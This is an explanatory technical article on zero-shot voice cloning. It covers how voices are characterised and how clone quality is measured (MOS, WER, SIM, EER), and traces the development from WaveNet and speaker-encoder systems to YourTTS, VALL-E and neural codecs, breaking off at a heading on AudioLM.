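# Zero-shot voice cloning: how a few seconds of audio became enough, and the impersonation that followed

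## What a voice copy consists of and how its quality is measured

Voice cloning produces artificial speech in a particular person's voice. Most of it builds on text-to-speech (TTS), software that turns text into speech. Its uses include dubbing, games and replacement voices for people who are losing the ability to speak. Fraudsters and political impersonators use it too.

For a long time, developers made a synthetic voice by recording one speaker for hundreds of hours and training a system that spoke only in that voice. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, contrasts this with the modern method of training one system on tens of thousands of hours of speech from thousands of people. To copy a voice that was not in the training data, the user supplies the text and perhaps three seconds of that voice, called the reference clip. This is zero-shot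 voice cloning, "zero-shot" because the system needs no training on the new speaker.

### What makes a voice recognisable

Speech begins in the larynx, where air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate and buzz. Listeners hear the rate of vibration as pitch. The buzz then travels through the throat, mouth and nose, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Phoneticians call the strengthened frequency ranges formants. Formants shift as the tongue and lips move, which makes "ee" sound different from "ah", but their average spacing depends on the size of the speaker's vocal tract. Two people who sing the same vowel on the same note therefore still sound different, and that remaining difference is called timbre.

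Locating a voice on these scales takes very little speech. In *Norm-Based Coding of Voice Identity in Human Auditory Cortex*, Latinus, McAleer and colleagues (2013) used recordings of 32 men and 32 women saying the single syllable "had". They measured each recording's pitch, the average spacing of its formants, and its ratio of regular sound to noise, which drops when a voice is breathy or rough. These measurements place each voice at a point in a three-dimensional space. A voice's distance from the average voice of the same sex accounted for 53 percent of the variation in how distinctive listeners found it. Much of the difference between voices comes from pitch and vocal tract size. In *Listeners form average-based representations of individual voice identities*, researchers turned each speaker's sentences into four clearly different voices by shifting only those two properties.

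Anatomy is only part of a voice. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from behaviour, which includes accent, rhythm, habits of pronunciation and the way a person runs words together. Some speakers let their voice creak or turn breathy, or stretch the last syllable of a phrase. A clip of a few seconds contains much less information about behaviour than about anatomy. Every vowel carries the resonances of the vocal tract, but three seconds of talk is only eight or nine words, with perhaps one pause and quite possibly no question or laugh.

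The clip also records the speaker in only one state. People change their voices when they talk to a child or in a noisy café, and colds, moods and age change them further. *Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which listeners sorted 30 clips from a television show, each about three seconds long, by speaker. The clips came from two people the listeners didn't know, but the listeners thought there were between four and nine. Most of their mistakes were splitting one person's clips among several speakers, and they seldom grouped the two people together.

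### From text to sound

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the classic TTS system as a three-step process. A front end converts written text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of the language. An acoustic model then turns the phonemes into a mel spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into audio.

A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness showing how much energy each frequency carries at each moment. A mel spectrogram spaces the frequencies roughly as people hear them, giving more room to the low frequencies, where listeners hear fine differences. A common formula converts a frequency of f hertz into 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels. The range from 0 to 1,000 hertz takes up 1,000 mels, while the range from 1,000 to 8,000 hertz takes up only 1,840.

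Generating a spectrogram first makes the task manageable. One second of audio at a common sampling rate consists of 24,000 numbers, far more than the acoustic model needs to determine how long each sound lasts, how the pitch moves and what timbre the voice has. All of that is visible in the spectrogram, where the overtones of the voice appear as fine stripes and the formants as broad bands. The spectrogram leaves out the exact alignment of the sound waves, so the vocoder has to supply it. To change the speaker, the acoustic model must produce a different spectrogram for the same words. Many newer systems use compressed codes instead of a spectrogram, but they too produce a compact description before the waveform.

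Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One component extracts the words from a recording and another tracks the pitch. A conversion model combines both with a description of the target voice, and a vocoder again produces the audio. TTS needs only a typed sentence but has to invent the delivery, whereas conversion needs somebody to speak the sentence and keeps much of that person's delivery. It also tends to keep features that should have changed, such as the speaker's accent. According to Sun and colleagues, conversion models usually carry over the target's timbre and average intonation but do not reliably reproduce the target's accent.

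### Why a short clip can be enough

Before zero-shot systems, developers usually cloned a voice by fine-tuning a trained TTS model. They continued its training on minutes or hours of one person's speech, which changed the model's internal settings. The copies were good, but each new voice took time and computing power, careless training could damage what the model had learned earlier, and developers had to store a separate version of the model for every person. Zero-shot cloning leaves the model unchanged. The clip is another input, like the text, so switching to a new voice only requires a new clip.

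A short clip is enough because voices vary in regular ways. Suppose that a clip contains the vowel "ah" but never "oo". The same vocal tract shapes both vowels, so a speaker whose "ah" indicates a short tract will have an "oo" to match. The model learns such patterns by training on the speech of thousands of people. Because it has already learned in detail how voices differ, the clip only has to provide enough information to identify the voice that the user wants.

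The same mechanism explains a typical failure. The model uses its training voices to fill in whatever the clip does not specify. Sun and colleagues point out that models trained to keep their average error low drift towards the average speaker. Their speech sounds human but lacks the individual's distinctive traits. A clone can therefore sound natural without resembling the speaker, so testing for one quality does not measure the other.

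### Asking listeners

The oldest measure is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers use it to measure both naturalness and likeness to the original speaker. In the listening test for *UniSS* (2025), a speech translation system that keeps the speaker's voice, six bilingual listeners rated naturalness from "Definitely unnatural" to "Definitely natural" and likeness from "Definitely Different" to "Definitely the same".

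In a comparative version, CMOS, listeners hear two recordings and rate one against the other, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, put all three questions to 200 listeners. They tested 20 openly available cloning systems released between 2022 and 2024, on audiobooks, YouTube videos and children's speech. A few of the results, with margins of error of up to 0.25 points:

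| | Naturalness (MOS) | Naturalness beside real speech (CMOS) | Likeness (MOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 3.70 | 0.00 | 4.37 |
| Vevo | 3.36 | +0.08 | 4.01 |
| MaskGCT | 3.28 | −0.17 | 4.39 |
| TorToiSe | 3.22 | −0.57 | 2.73 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 2.81 | −0.57 | 3.82 |

TorToiSe scored 0.41 points higher than GPT-SoVITS on naturalness but more than a full point lower on likeness. MaskGCT equalled real recordings on likeness, though listeners rated it less natural than real speech. A listener may therefore recognise the speaker in a voice that sounds artificial, or hear a natural voice that sounds like someone else. This means a naturalness score alone does not show that a system can clone a voice.

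Genuine human speech, in the top row, scored 3.70 out of 5, so a system at 3.4 in this test came fairly close to it. A 3.4 from other listeners hearing other recordings might mean something quite different. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, tell reviewers that MOS values from separate tests cannot be compared at all. They add that "naturalness" is a vague word that listeners interpret in their own ways, and that ratings of good systems now cluster near the top of the scale.

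Side-by-side comparison brings out finer differences, and its results can disagree with those from individual ratings. Vevo trailed real speech by a third of a point when listeners rated recordings one at a time, but they had no clear preference when they heard the two together. TorToiSe and GPT-SoVITS were well apart on MOS but tied on CMOS. A tie is weak evidence that two systems are equal, because a small or careless test can also miss a real difference. A CMOS score is also always relative to the other recording in the comparison.

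Likeness ratings are also limited because the raters usually do not know the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues note that this makes rhythm and habits of speech hard to judge. A clone that strangers rate highly may therefore not convince the speaker's family.

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers use software to predict the MOS instead. Cooper and colleagues object to calling the output a MOS because it isn't anyone's opinion. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) compared three of these predictors and found that one was biased towards short clips, sometimes scoring them above the scale's maximum of 5.

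### Measuring by software

Word error rate (WER) measures how accurately a clone speaks the intended text. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and software counts the words that the transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds. The WER is that count divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the text is "please call me back tonight" and the recogniser returns "please call back tonight", one of the five words is missing and the WER is 20 percent. For Chinese and some other languages, researchers use the character error rate (CER), which counts characters instead of words.

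WER doesn't measure whose voice the clone sounds like. The recogniser's own mistakes count as the clone's errors, and a missing "the" counts as much as a missing "not". In Minixhofer and colleagues' data, WER correlated only weakly with listeners' ratings, at between −0.11 and −0.45, where −1 would mean that fewer errors always went with higher ratings. WER also depends on the choice of test sentences. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate TTS, reports a WER for MaskGCT of 2.63 percent on one common set of 40 recordings and 4.22 percent on a set of 1,234 from the same collection.

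For likeness, the standard automatic measure is the similarity score (SIM). It relies on speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that a network trained to tell speakers apart computes from a recording. Recordings of the same person yield lists that point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how well they agree:

SIM(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings often have a few hundred numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the real recording gives a = (3, 4) and the clone gives b = (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the SIM is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the angle between the vectors is about 16 degrees. A different speaker with the embedding (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 against the real recording. SIM ranges from −1 to 1, where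 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

Of the two automatic measures, SIM matches listeners' ratings more closely. The better embedding networks in the test by Minixhofer and colleagues reached an average correlation of about 0.6 with those ratings. But what counts as similar depends on the network. From embeddings of more than a thousand speakers, Carbonneau and colleagues could recover average pitch and voice quality well, but not speaking rate, the length of sounds or the rise and fall of pitch. A clone with the right timbre and somebody else's rhythm can therefore score high. Above a certain SIM score, listeners also hear little benefit from further gains.

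Different networks produce different ranges of SIM values, so a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what two genuine recordings of the same person score on the same network. In tasks where the system continues a real recording, some researchers leave that recording out of the comparison and others include it. Yang and colleagues show a case in which this choice alone moves the score from 0.754 to 0.905.

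The equal error rate (EER) measures how often decisions based on such scores are wrong. A speaker verifier, the software that checks a caller's identity by voice, accepts a recording if its similarity to the enrolled voice exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects the real person more often. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the verifier accepts impostors and rejects genuine speakers equally often. If a verifier at that threshold rejects 8 of 100 genuine recordings and accepts 8 of 100 clones, the EER is 8 percent.

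A bank wants a verifier with an EER near 0, but someone testing a cloning system against genuine recordings hopes for 50 percent, where the verifier does no better than chance. The EER misses whatever the underlying embeddings miss, and it can also change for reasons unrelated to the speaker's identity. When Carbonneau and colleagues randomly split the genuine recordings of single speakers into two groups, they got the expected 50 percent. When they put the short recordings in one group and the long ones in the other, the EER fell to between 30 and 39 percent. A simple tone filter, which doesn't change the speaker's identity to a human ear, lowered it to 1 percent on one widely used network. Differences in clip length or sound quality can therefore make a good clone look like a bad one.

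### How many seconds it takes

These measures can show how much of a voice a short clip supplies, which differs by system. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), which adds cloned speech to a video generator, found that similarity dropped sharply with clips under two seconds and stopped improving beyond four. Listeners in the tests of *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) rated likeness at 3.87 with two seconds of reference audio and 4.03 with eight, a gain not much larger than the margin of error.

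Other systems keep improving with longer clips. In *RSE-TTS* (2026), the average SIM for 30 speakers rose from 0.378 with a three-second clip to 0.448 with six seconds, 0.518 with twelve and 0.569 with twenty-four. The paper compared each clone with a separate real recording, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the clip itself. The SIM of *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, rose from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at twenty to thirty, but with a two-minute clip its CER reached 90 percent. That test covered only four speakers, and the failure reflects the limits of the model more than any property of voices.

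Copying a person's manner of speaking takes an even longer recording. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) tests a system built to pick up delivery from long recordings, using between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of reference speech. The system's similarity score hardly changed across that range, but speaking rate, emphasis and intonation came closer to the real speaker's and were usually best at around ten minutes.

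## 2016 to 2022: speaker embeddings remove the need for retraining

In 2016 synthetic speech began to sound much more human, but copying a particular person's voice still took at least 20 minutes of their speech, and usually many hours. By 2022 anyone could download a system that worked from a few seconds. Most of that change came from using a separate network to turn a clip into a speaker embedding, which a text-to-speech model can use without further training.

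### WaveNet and Voco

In 2016, most commercial TTS systems made new sentences by joining short fragments from long recordings of one speaker. Switching to another speaker meant recording a whole new database, as van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) point out in *WaveNet*, a blog post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

WaveNet, which DeepMind published that September, generates the waveform itself. It produces the numbers that make up the audio, called samples, one at a time. The technical paper, by van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), writes the probability of a recording as a product:

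p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one sample given the samples before it. At every step the network assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and feeds it back as input for the next step. Researchers call models that build a sequence this way autoregressive. The method was slow, but listeners rated WaveNet's American English at 4.21 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for Google's best fragment-joining system and 4.55 for real speech.

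That voice came from 24.6 hours of recordings of one professional speaker. In another experiment, van den Oord and colleagues trained a single WaveNet on 109 people. To select a voice, they gave the network a list of 109 numbers, all 0 except a 1 in that speaker's place. Adding speakers improved the model's predictions, which suggests it reused what it had learned from one voice for the others. But the list had no place for a 110th person, so the model could only imitate people from its training data.

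Adobe demonstrated Voco at a conference in November 2016. According to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016), it needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech before it could speak typed words in that person's voice. Adobe called it a research project and never released it. Its presenter, Zeyu Jin, said in an interview for fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that it did not use deep learning, though many viewers had assumed it did.

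Voco was a refined form of cutting and pasting. *VoCo* (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2017) describes how the software adds a word to a recording. It first generates the word in a stock synthetic voice that resembles the speaker's. It then searches the speaker's own recording for snippets that sound like parts of that word, joins them with as few breaks as possible, and blends the result into the sentence. In one example, it built "purchase" from pieces of "pursue", "speeches" and "this".

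Jin and colleagues told listeners that each sentence they heard might contain one edited word. The listeners still judged 57 percent of Voco's automatic edits to female voices, and 68 percent of those to male voices, to be original recordings. Two audio experts who edited by hand took 15 to 36 minutes per word and got lower ratings. fxguide had reported that Voco could create whole new sentences, but Jin and colleagues limited it to a word or short phrase, because the rhythm and intonation came from the stock voice and sounded unnatural over longer stretches.

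Voco could not have worked from a few seconds of speech because it reused the speaker's own sounds, and the recording had to contain nearly every combination that a new word might need. A neural network trained on many people's voices needs only some description of the new voice. In 2018 two research teams worked out how to produce that description.

### Retraining the model or predicting the embedding

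A multi-speaker TTS model can represent each training speaker with a learned embedding instead of WaveNet's list of zeros and a single one. Training adjusts these embeddings along with the rest of the model so that each one helps reproduce its speaker's recordings. Cloning a new voice then requires finding an embedding for a speaker the model wasn't trained on.

Arık, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared two ways of doing this in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018). They trained their model on 820 hours of speech by 2,484 people from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They then cloned the voices of 108 speakers from VCTK, a collection of sentences read by English speakers with various accents.

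Developers can add a new voice by fine-tuning the model on the person's clips and their transcripts, adjusting either all of the model's parameters or only the new speaker's embedding. Alternatively, they can use a second network, called a speaker encoder, which computes an embedding directly from the clips and needs no transcript.

When Arık and colleagues trained the encoder together with the TTS model from the start, the encoder tended to produce an average voice. They therefore trained the TTS model first, which gave them an embedding for every training speaker, and then trained the encoder to predict those embeddings from recordings.

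| | Fine-tune the whole model | Fine-tune the embedding only | Predict the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to clone a voice | 0.5 to 5 minutes | About 8 hours | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds |
| Numbers stored per speaker | About 25 million | 128 | 512 |
| Naturalness with 1 clip / 10 clips (out of 5) | 2.32 / 3.16 | 2.27 / 2.67 | 2.76 / 2.79 |
| Likeness with 1 clip / 10 clips (out of 4) | 2.59 / 3.16 | 2.66 / 2.95 | 2.48 / 2.85 |

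On this likeness scale, two real recordings of the same person scored 3.91, and recordings of different people scored 1.52. Fine-tuning on a single clip brought no clear gain in likeness over a predicted embedding, and the speech sounded less natural. A model with 25 million adjustable settings easily fits the incidental features of one clip instead of the voice. With ten clips, fine-tuning the whole model scored more than 0.3 points higher than the predicted embedding on both likeness and naturalness. Arık and colleagues concluded that some of what distinguishes a speaker lies outside the embedding, in the rest of the model.

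With only one clip, then, the method that needed less computation worked about as well as the one that needed more. But none of the copies sounded very human. In the same test, real speech scored 4.66 for naturalness and the TTS model itself only 2.61. Arık and colleagues blamed noisy training recordings and suggested replacing their simple vocoder with WaveNet.

### An encoder trained to tell people apart

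A few months later, a team at Google used WaveNet as the vocoder and changed how the encoder learned. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes three networks that the team trained separately.

Jia and colleagues trained the speaker encoder for speaker verification, to tell people apart. They used 36 million voice searches by 18,000 people in the United States, each with an anonymous speaker label but no transcript. The encoder takes the mel spectrogram of a 1.6-second segment and computes an embedding of 256 numbers. Training raises the cosine similarity between embeddings of the same speaker and lowers it between embeddings of different speakers. To process a new clip, the encoder divides it into overlapping 0.8-second windows (about eleven for a five-second clip), computes an embedding for each and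 averages the embeddings.

The synthesiser, a version of Google's earlier single-voice system Tacotron 2, turns phonemes into a mel spectrogram. Jia and colleagues had the network process the phonemes first, then attached the same 256-number embedding to the result at every step, so that each sound came with a description of the voice. In training, they computed the embedding from a recording with the already trained speaker encoder, and the synthesiser learned to reproduce that recording's spectrogram from the embedding and the transcript. They trained one version on VCTK and another on 436 hours of LibriSpeech.

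The WaveNet vocoder then turns the spectrogram into audio. It doesn't receive the embedding, because the spectrogram already contains the details of the voice. The reference clip can contain any words.

A network trained to compare voices can also help to create them, because the two tasks need much the same information. The recordings in the verification task differ in their words and background noise, so neither reliably identifies the speaker. The encoder has to rely on properties that stay fairly constant when one person talks, such as pitch range and formants. The synthesiser needs these properties too, and it can't get them from the text. During its training, the embedding is the only input that indicates whose voice to produce, so the synthesiser has to use it to reduce the error caused by differences between speakers.

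The synthesiser can then handle a new voice because similar voices have similar embeddings. It has learned how the spectrogram changes with the embedding, and a new speaker's embedding usually falls among those of the training speakers. Jia and colleagues also gave the synthesiser random embeddings that came from no real speaker. It produced voices unlike any in the training data, which listeners rated at 3.65 for naturalness, so it had learned more than a set of fixed voices.

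Separating the networks has a practical advantage too. TTS training needs clean recordings with accurate transcripts, which are expensive. Verification needs neither, so developers can train the encoder on many more people. The separation did not improve likeness by itself. When Jia and colleagues trained an encoder and synthesiser together on 1,200 speakers, listeners rated the likeness of new voices at 2.44, compared with 2.23 when they trained the two separately on the same speakers. The benefit came from the extra data:

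| Speakers used to train the encoder | Numbers in the embedding | Likeness of new voices (MOS) | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 64 | 2.23 | 16.6% |
| 2,400 | 256 | 2.43 | 12.0% |
| 8,400 | 256 | 2.54 | 10.1% |
| 18,000 | 256 | 3.03 | 5.1% |

For the EER, a separate verifier compared each clone with the enrolled voices of 21 real people. A low EER means that clones match their own targets and nobody else. Both measures improved steadily as the number of training speakers rose, but the encoders also differed in other ways. The one trained on the fewest speakers had a shorter embedding, and the one trained on the most used Google's own voice searches instead of public recordings. Between 2,400 and 8,400 speakers, where the embedding stayed the same size, likeness rose by only 0.11 points, about as much as the margin of error.

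The synthesiser also needed to be trained on a variety of speakers. When Jia and colleagues trained it on 98 VCTK speakers and had it clone voices from LibriSpeech, listeners rated the speech 4.28 for naturalness but 1.82 for likeness. Real recordings of two different people of the same sex scored 1.83 for likeness, so the cloned speech sounded about as much like the target as another person of the same sex would.

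### How close the copies came

With the 18,000-speaker encoder, and with the synthesiser cloning new speakers from the same collection it was trained on, the results were much better:

| Likeness (MOS) | VCTK | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of the same person | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Clone of a person in the synthesiser's training data | 4.22 | 3.28 |
| Clone of a new person | 3.28 | 3.03 |
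| Real recordings of two people of the same sex | 2.25 | 1.83 |

For similarity, a clone of a new person scored roughly halfway between a stranger's voice and the person's real voice. On the VCTK voices, new speakers scored almost a point lower than speakers from the training data. Naturalness did not show the same drop. New voices scored 4.20 and 4.12, within about 0.3 points of real speech.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether software could tell the clones from the people they copied. They enrolled ten real speakers and their clones as twenty separate voices, and had the verifier sort new recordings among them. Its equal error rate was 2.86 percent. A clone's embedding typically had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with recordings of the real person, but above 0.7 with other clones of that person, so the clones shared some trait that the real recordings lacked. They concluded that the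 system can imitate a speaker, but "not well enough to be confusable with a real speaker".

Jia and colleagues, who had named impersonation without consent as a possible misuse, presented this partly as a safety result. It is weak reassurance, because the verifier had examples of both the real voice and the clone to compare, whereas someone answering the phone has only a memory of the real voice and may not suspect anything. The first reported fraud with an apparently cloned voice came a year later, in 2019.

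The paper reports two flaws in the clones. The encoder's training data contained only North American speech, and many VCTK speakers are British, so some clones had the wrong accent. Some listeners rated them lower for it, while a few said the tone and inflection were still very similar. The system also failed to separate a person's voice from the way they were speaking in the clip, so the clone sometimes copied an uneven or emotional delivery into an unrelated sentence.

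The embedding itself was another limit. Likeness scores on VCTK rose from 2.85 with one second of reference speech to 3.17 with two and 3.31 with three, but were no better with five seconds (3.28) or ten (3.18). Jia and colleagues attributed this to the embedding's small capacity. A vector of 256 numbers can encode that a voice is deep and slightly nasal, but little about how the person pronounces particular words or where they pause, however long the clip. They suggested going back to fine-tuning when more audio was available.

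### Voice conversion through a bottleneck

Speaker embeddings also made zero-shot voice conversion possible. A conversion system has to remove the original voice from a recording before it can add a new one. Many earlier systems learned to do this from pairs of recordings in which two people read the same sentences. Such pairs are scarce, and none are available for a speaker who is new to the system.

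Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *AUTOVC*, found a way to train without them. Their system, AutoVC, has a speaker encoder much like Google's, a content encoder that compresses the source speech into a short code, and a decoder that builds a spectrogram from the code and a speaker embedding. In training, the code and the embedding always come from the same person, and the system only has to rebuild the original recording. With X for the original spectrogram, X̂ for the rebuilt one and C for the content encoder, training minimises

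‖X̂ − X‖² + λ‖C(X̂) − C(X)‖₁

The first term penalises differences between the two spectrograms. The second, weighted by λ, penalises differences between their codes, so that the rebuilt speech keeps the same content.

The separation comes from the size of the code, since the formula has no term for changing a voice. One second of the spectrogram contains 5,000 numbers, and the code has room for only 125, so the content encoder must discard most of the information. The decoder already receives the speaker's identity through the embedding, so omitting it from the code harms the reconstruction least. If the code is just large enough for everything else, it carries the words and the delivery but no information about the original voice.

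To convert a voice, the user replaces the original speaker's embedding with the target's. As in training, the decoder then receives a code that doesn't identify the speaker and an embedding of the target. Nothing in these inputs distinguishes a conversion from an ordinary reconstruction, so the decoder should do both equally well.

This argument depends on choosing the right size for the code, and Qian and colleagues tested three. With about 4,000 numbers per second, the system rebuilt speech very accurately, with an error of 3.85, but the code kept much of the original voice, and a classifier could use it to identify which of 40 people was speaking in 70.5 percent of cases. With about 16 numbers per second, the classifier's accuracy fell to 7.5 percent, but the reconstruction error rose to 34.6 because part of the content was lost too. The size they chose gave an error of 8.59 and a classifier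 accuracy of 12 percent. Guessing would have been right 2.5 percent of the time, so even this code kept some trace of the speaker.

AutoVC needed about 20 seconds of the target's speech. It scored above 3 for naturalness in most settings, compared with about 4.5 typically for natural speech. Likeness to the target held up when either the source or the target speaker came from the training data, but dropped clearly when both were new, which is the case that matters most for a general tool. *StarGAN-ZSVC* (2021), a later conversion system, credits AutoVC with introducing zero-shot conversion and notes that only a handful of models could do it two years later.

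### Tools for the public

Many people first heard convincing cloned voices through 15.ai, a free website that an anonymous developer opened in March 2020. Visitors typed a line and heard it in the voice of a cartoon or video game character. The name referred to the developer's claim that 15 seconds of audio was enough to clone a voice. Users could only choose from a fixed list of characters, so the site did not offer them zero-shot cloning. By May 2020 it had produced more than 4.2 million audio files. It went offline in September 2022 because of legal problems over copyright.

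Casanova, Weber and colleagues (2021) released the code and trained models for *YourTTS*, so anyone could download it and use it with a clip of their choice, which 15.ai did not allow. YourTTS was probably the best open system of 2022, and the VALL-E paper used it as a baseline in 2023.

YourTTS keeps the separate speaker encoder but replaces the rest of Google's design with one based on VITS, a TTS model that trains the synthesiser and vocoder as a single network. Instead of using a mel spectrogram, the network learns its own intermediate description of the sound, which avoids the mismatch that can arise between parts trained separately. YourTTS also supplies the speaker embedding to the parts that determine the length of each sound, the intermediate description and the final waveform, whereas Jia and colleagues supplied it only to the synthesiser.

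Casanova and colleagues also tried training directly for similarity. They added a term to the training objective that rewards a high cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated and the real recording:

L = −(α / n) × Σ cos(φ(g), φ(h))

Here φ is the speaker encoder, g is a real recording, h is the generated version, n is the number of recordings in the batch, and α is a weight set to 9. The similarity score usually rose, but listeners heard no clear difference in likeness, and the audio may have become slightly worse. Casanova and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to copy the noise and distortion of the reference clip along with the voice.

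YourTTS came very close to real recordings on VCTK speakers it had not been trained on. The version trained on VCTK alone scored 4.21 for naturalness and 4.16 for likeness, compared with 4.26 and 4.19 for real speech. Earlier zero-shot systems had reported likeness scores of at most 3.99 on VCTK. Its SIM was 0.864, higher than the 0.824 for real recordings. A copy can't resemble a person more than that person does, so SIM must partly reflect something other than identity. Casanova and colleagues say breathing sounds in the real recordings may interfere with the scoring network.

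VCTK was also an easy test, because the new speakers read the same kind of sentences under the same conditions as the training speakers. On audiobook voices, the same version had a SIM of 0.754, far below the 0.931 for real recordings. Adding 1,151 audiobook speakers to the training data raised SIM to 0.856, though listeners' ratings of likeness rose only from 3.98 to 4.07.

YourTTS was the first zero-shot system to learn from several languages at once. Its Portuguese training data came from a single man, yet it could speak Portuguese in the voices of other people, including women. In the version trained on the most speakers, these copies scored 3.29 for likeness to men's voices and 2.84 for likeness to women's, while real Portuguese recordings scored 4.41. The model also mispronounced some words, especially in Portuguese, and sometimes gave sounds unnatural lengths.

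The same model can convert voices. For English speakers, it scored 4.20 for naturalness and 4.07 for likeness. Casanova and colleagues compared these scores with 3.54 and 1.91 for AutoVC, but they estimated AutoVC's scores from another team's graph, and the ratings came from different listeners. The gap in likeness is still large enough to suggest real progress.

Fine-tuning remained useful for voices far from the training data. Casanova and colleagues took four people from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, and retrained YourTTS on 20 to 61 seconds of speech from each. This made little difference for the two English speakers, whose zero-shot copies already scored within 0.1 points of real recordings on likeness. For the two Portuguese speakers, likeness rose from 2.77 to 4.43 for the woman, with 20 seconds of speech, and from 3.35 to 4.19 for the man, with 31 seconds. Both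 Portuguese copies sounded somewhat less natural afterwards, so Casanova and colleagues recommend using more than 45 seconds of speech.

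## 2023: speech generation becomes language modelling

YourTTS and the systems before it reduced the reference clip to a single speaker embedding and ignored the rest of the recording. In January 2023, Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced VALL-E, which keeps the whole clip, in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. VALL-E turns the clip into a sequence of codes and then continues that sequence, much as a chatbot continues text.

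A language model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In text, the items are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Raw audio has no such vocabulary, and its sequences are very long. Three seconds of audio at 24,000 samples per second contain 72,000 items. The models behind modern chatbots compare each item with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the length. VALL-E became practical because researchers had recently found a way to represent speech as a much shorter sequence.

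### Neural codecs and residual quantisation

A codec compresses sound for storage or transmission and rebuilds it afterwards. Engineers designed older codecs such as MP3 around what people can hear, whereas a neural audio codec learns the task from recordings. Its encoder turns short stretches of audio into vectors. A quantiser replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, called the codebook, and a decoder turns the entries back into audio. The compressed version needs only the entries' numbers, called codes.

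The difficulty is the size of the codebook. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), which describes a codec from Google, gives an example with 6,000 bits and 75 vectors, or frames, per second of audio, which is 80 bits per frame. A single codebook that used all 80 bits would need 2⁸⁰ entries, about a million billion billion, which no computer could store.

SoundStream uses residual quantisation instead, an older technique from signal processing. The first codebook gives a rough approximation of the frame. The quantiser subtracts this from the original, and the second codebook encodes what is left over. The third encodes what the second missed, and so on. With y for the original vector, Qᵢ for the closest entry in codebook i, and ŷ for the final approximation:

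r₁ = y

rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ − Qᵢ(rᵢ)

ŷ = Q₁(r₁) + Q₂(r₂) + … + Q₈(r₈)

Suppose a frame is the vector (7.4, 2.9) and the closest entry in the first codebook is (7, 3). The remainder is (0.4, −0.1). If the second codebook's closest entry to that remainder is (0.5, 0), the two entries add up to (7.5, 3), and only (−0.1, −0.1) is left for the third. Real frames have many more numbers, but the procedure is the same. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries together use 80 bits per frame, the same as the impossibly large single codebook, but the codec has to store only 8,192 entries.

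VALL-E uses EnCodec, a codec from Meta that Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022) present in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*. Its encoder produces one frame for every 320 samples, or 75 per second, so a 3-second clip has 225 frames. Eight codebooks each supply one code per frame, which makes 1,800 codes. Each code identifies one of 1,024 entries and takes 10 bits, so the clip fits into 18,000 bits. The uncompressed clip has 72,000 samples of 16 bits each, or 1,152,000 bits, 64 times as many.

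Défossez and colleagues asked listeners to score the quality of clean speech on a scale up to 100. The original recordings averaged 95.5. EnCodec scored 49.2 with two codebooks, 67.0 with four, 83.1 with eight and 90.6 with sixteen. Opus, a widely used conventional codec, scored 30.1 at the data rate EnCodec uses with eight codebooks. Speech rebuilt from eight codebooks therefore sounds good but not perfect, and any clone made from those codes has the same loss of quality. In 2025 and 2026 some developers replaced the codebooks with continuous vectors, which are still compressed but not rounded to the nearest codebook entry.

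Researchers usually describe the codebooks as running from coarse to fine, with the speaker's identity in the early ones and small acoustic details in the later ones. Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17 codecs in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*. They rebuilt recordings from only the first codebook, then the first two, and so on, and ran each version through software that classifies speakers. The speaker's sex needed the fewest codebooks, followed by fluency (whether the person stammered or repeated words). Emotion, accent and sounds such as laughter needed more, and age and voice quality, which includes huskiness and nasality, needed the most. The early codebooks may be enough to show that the speaker is a man, but copying a particular man's voice well also requires the later ones.

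### AudioLM continues a recording

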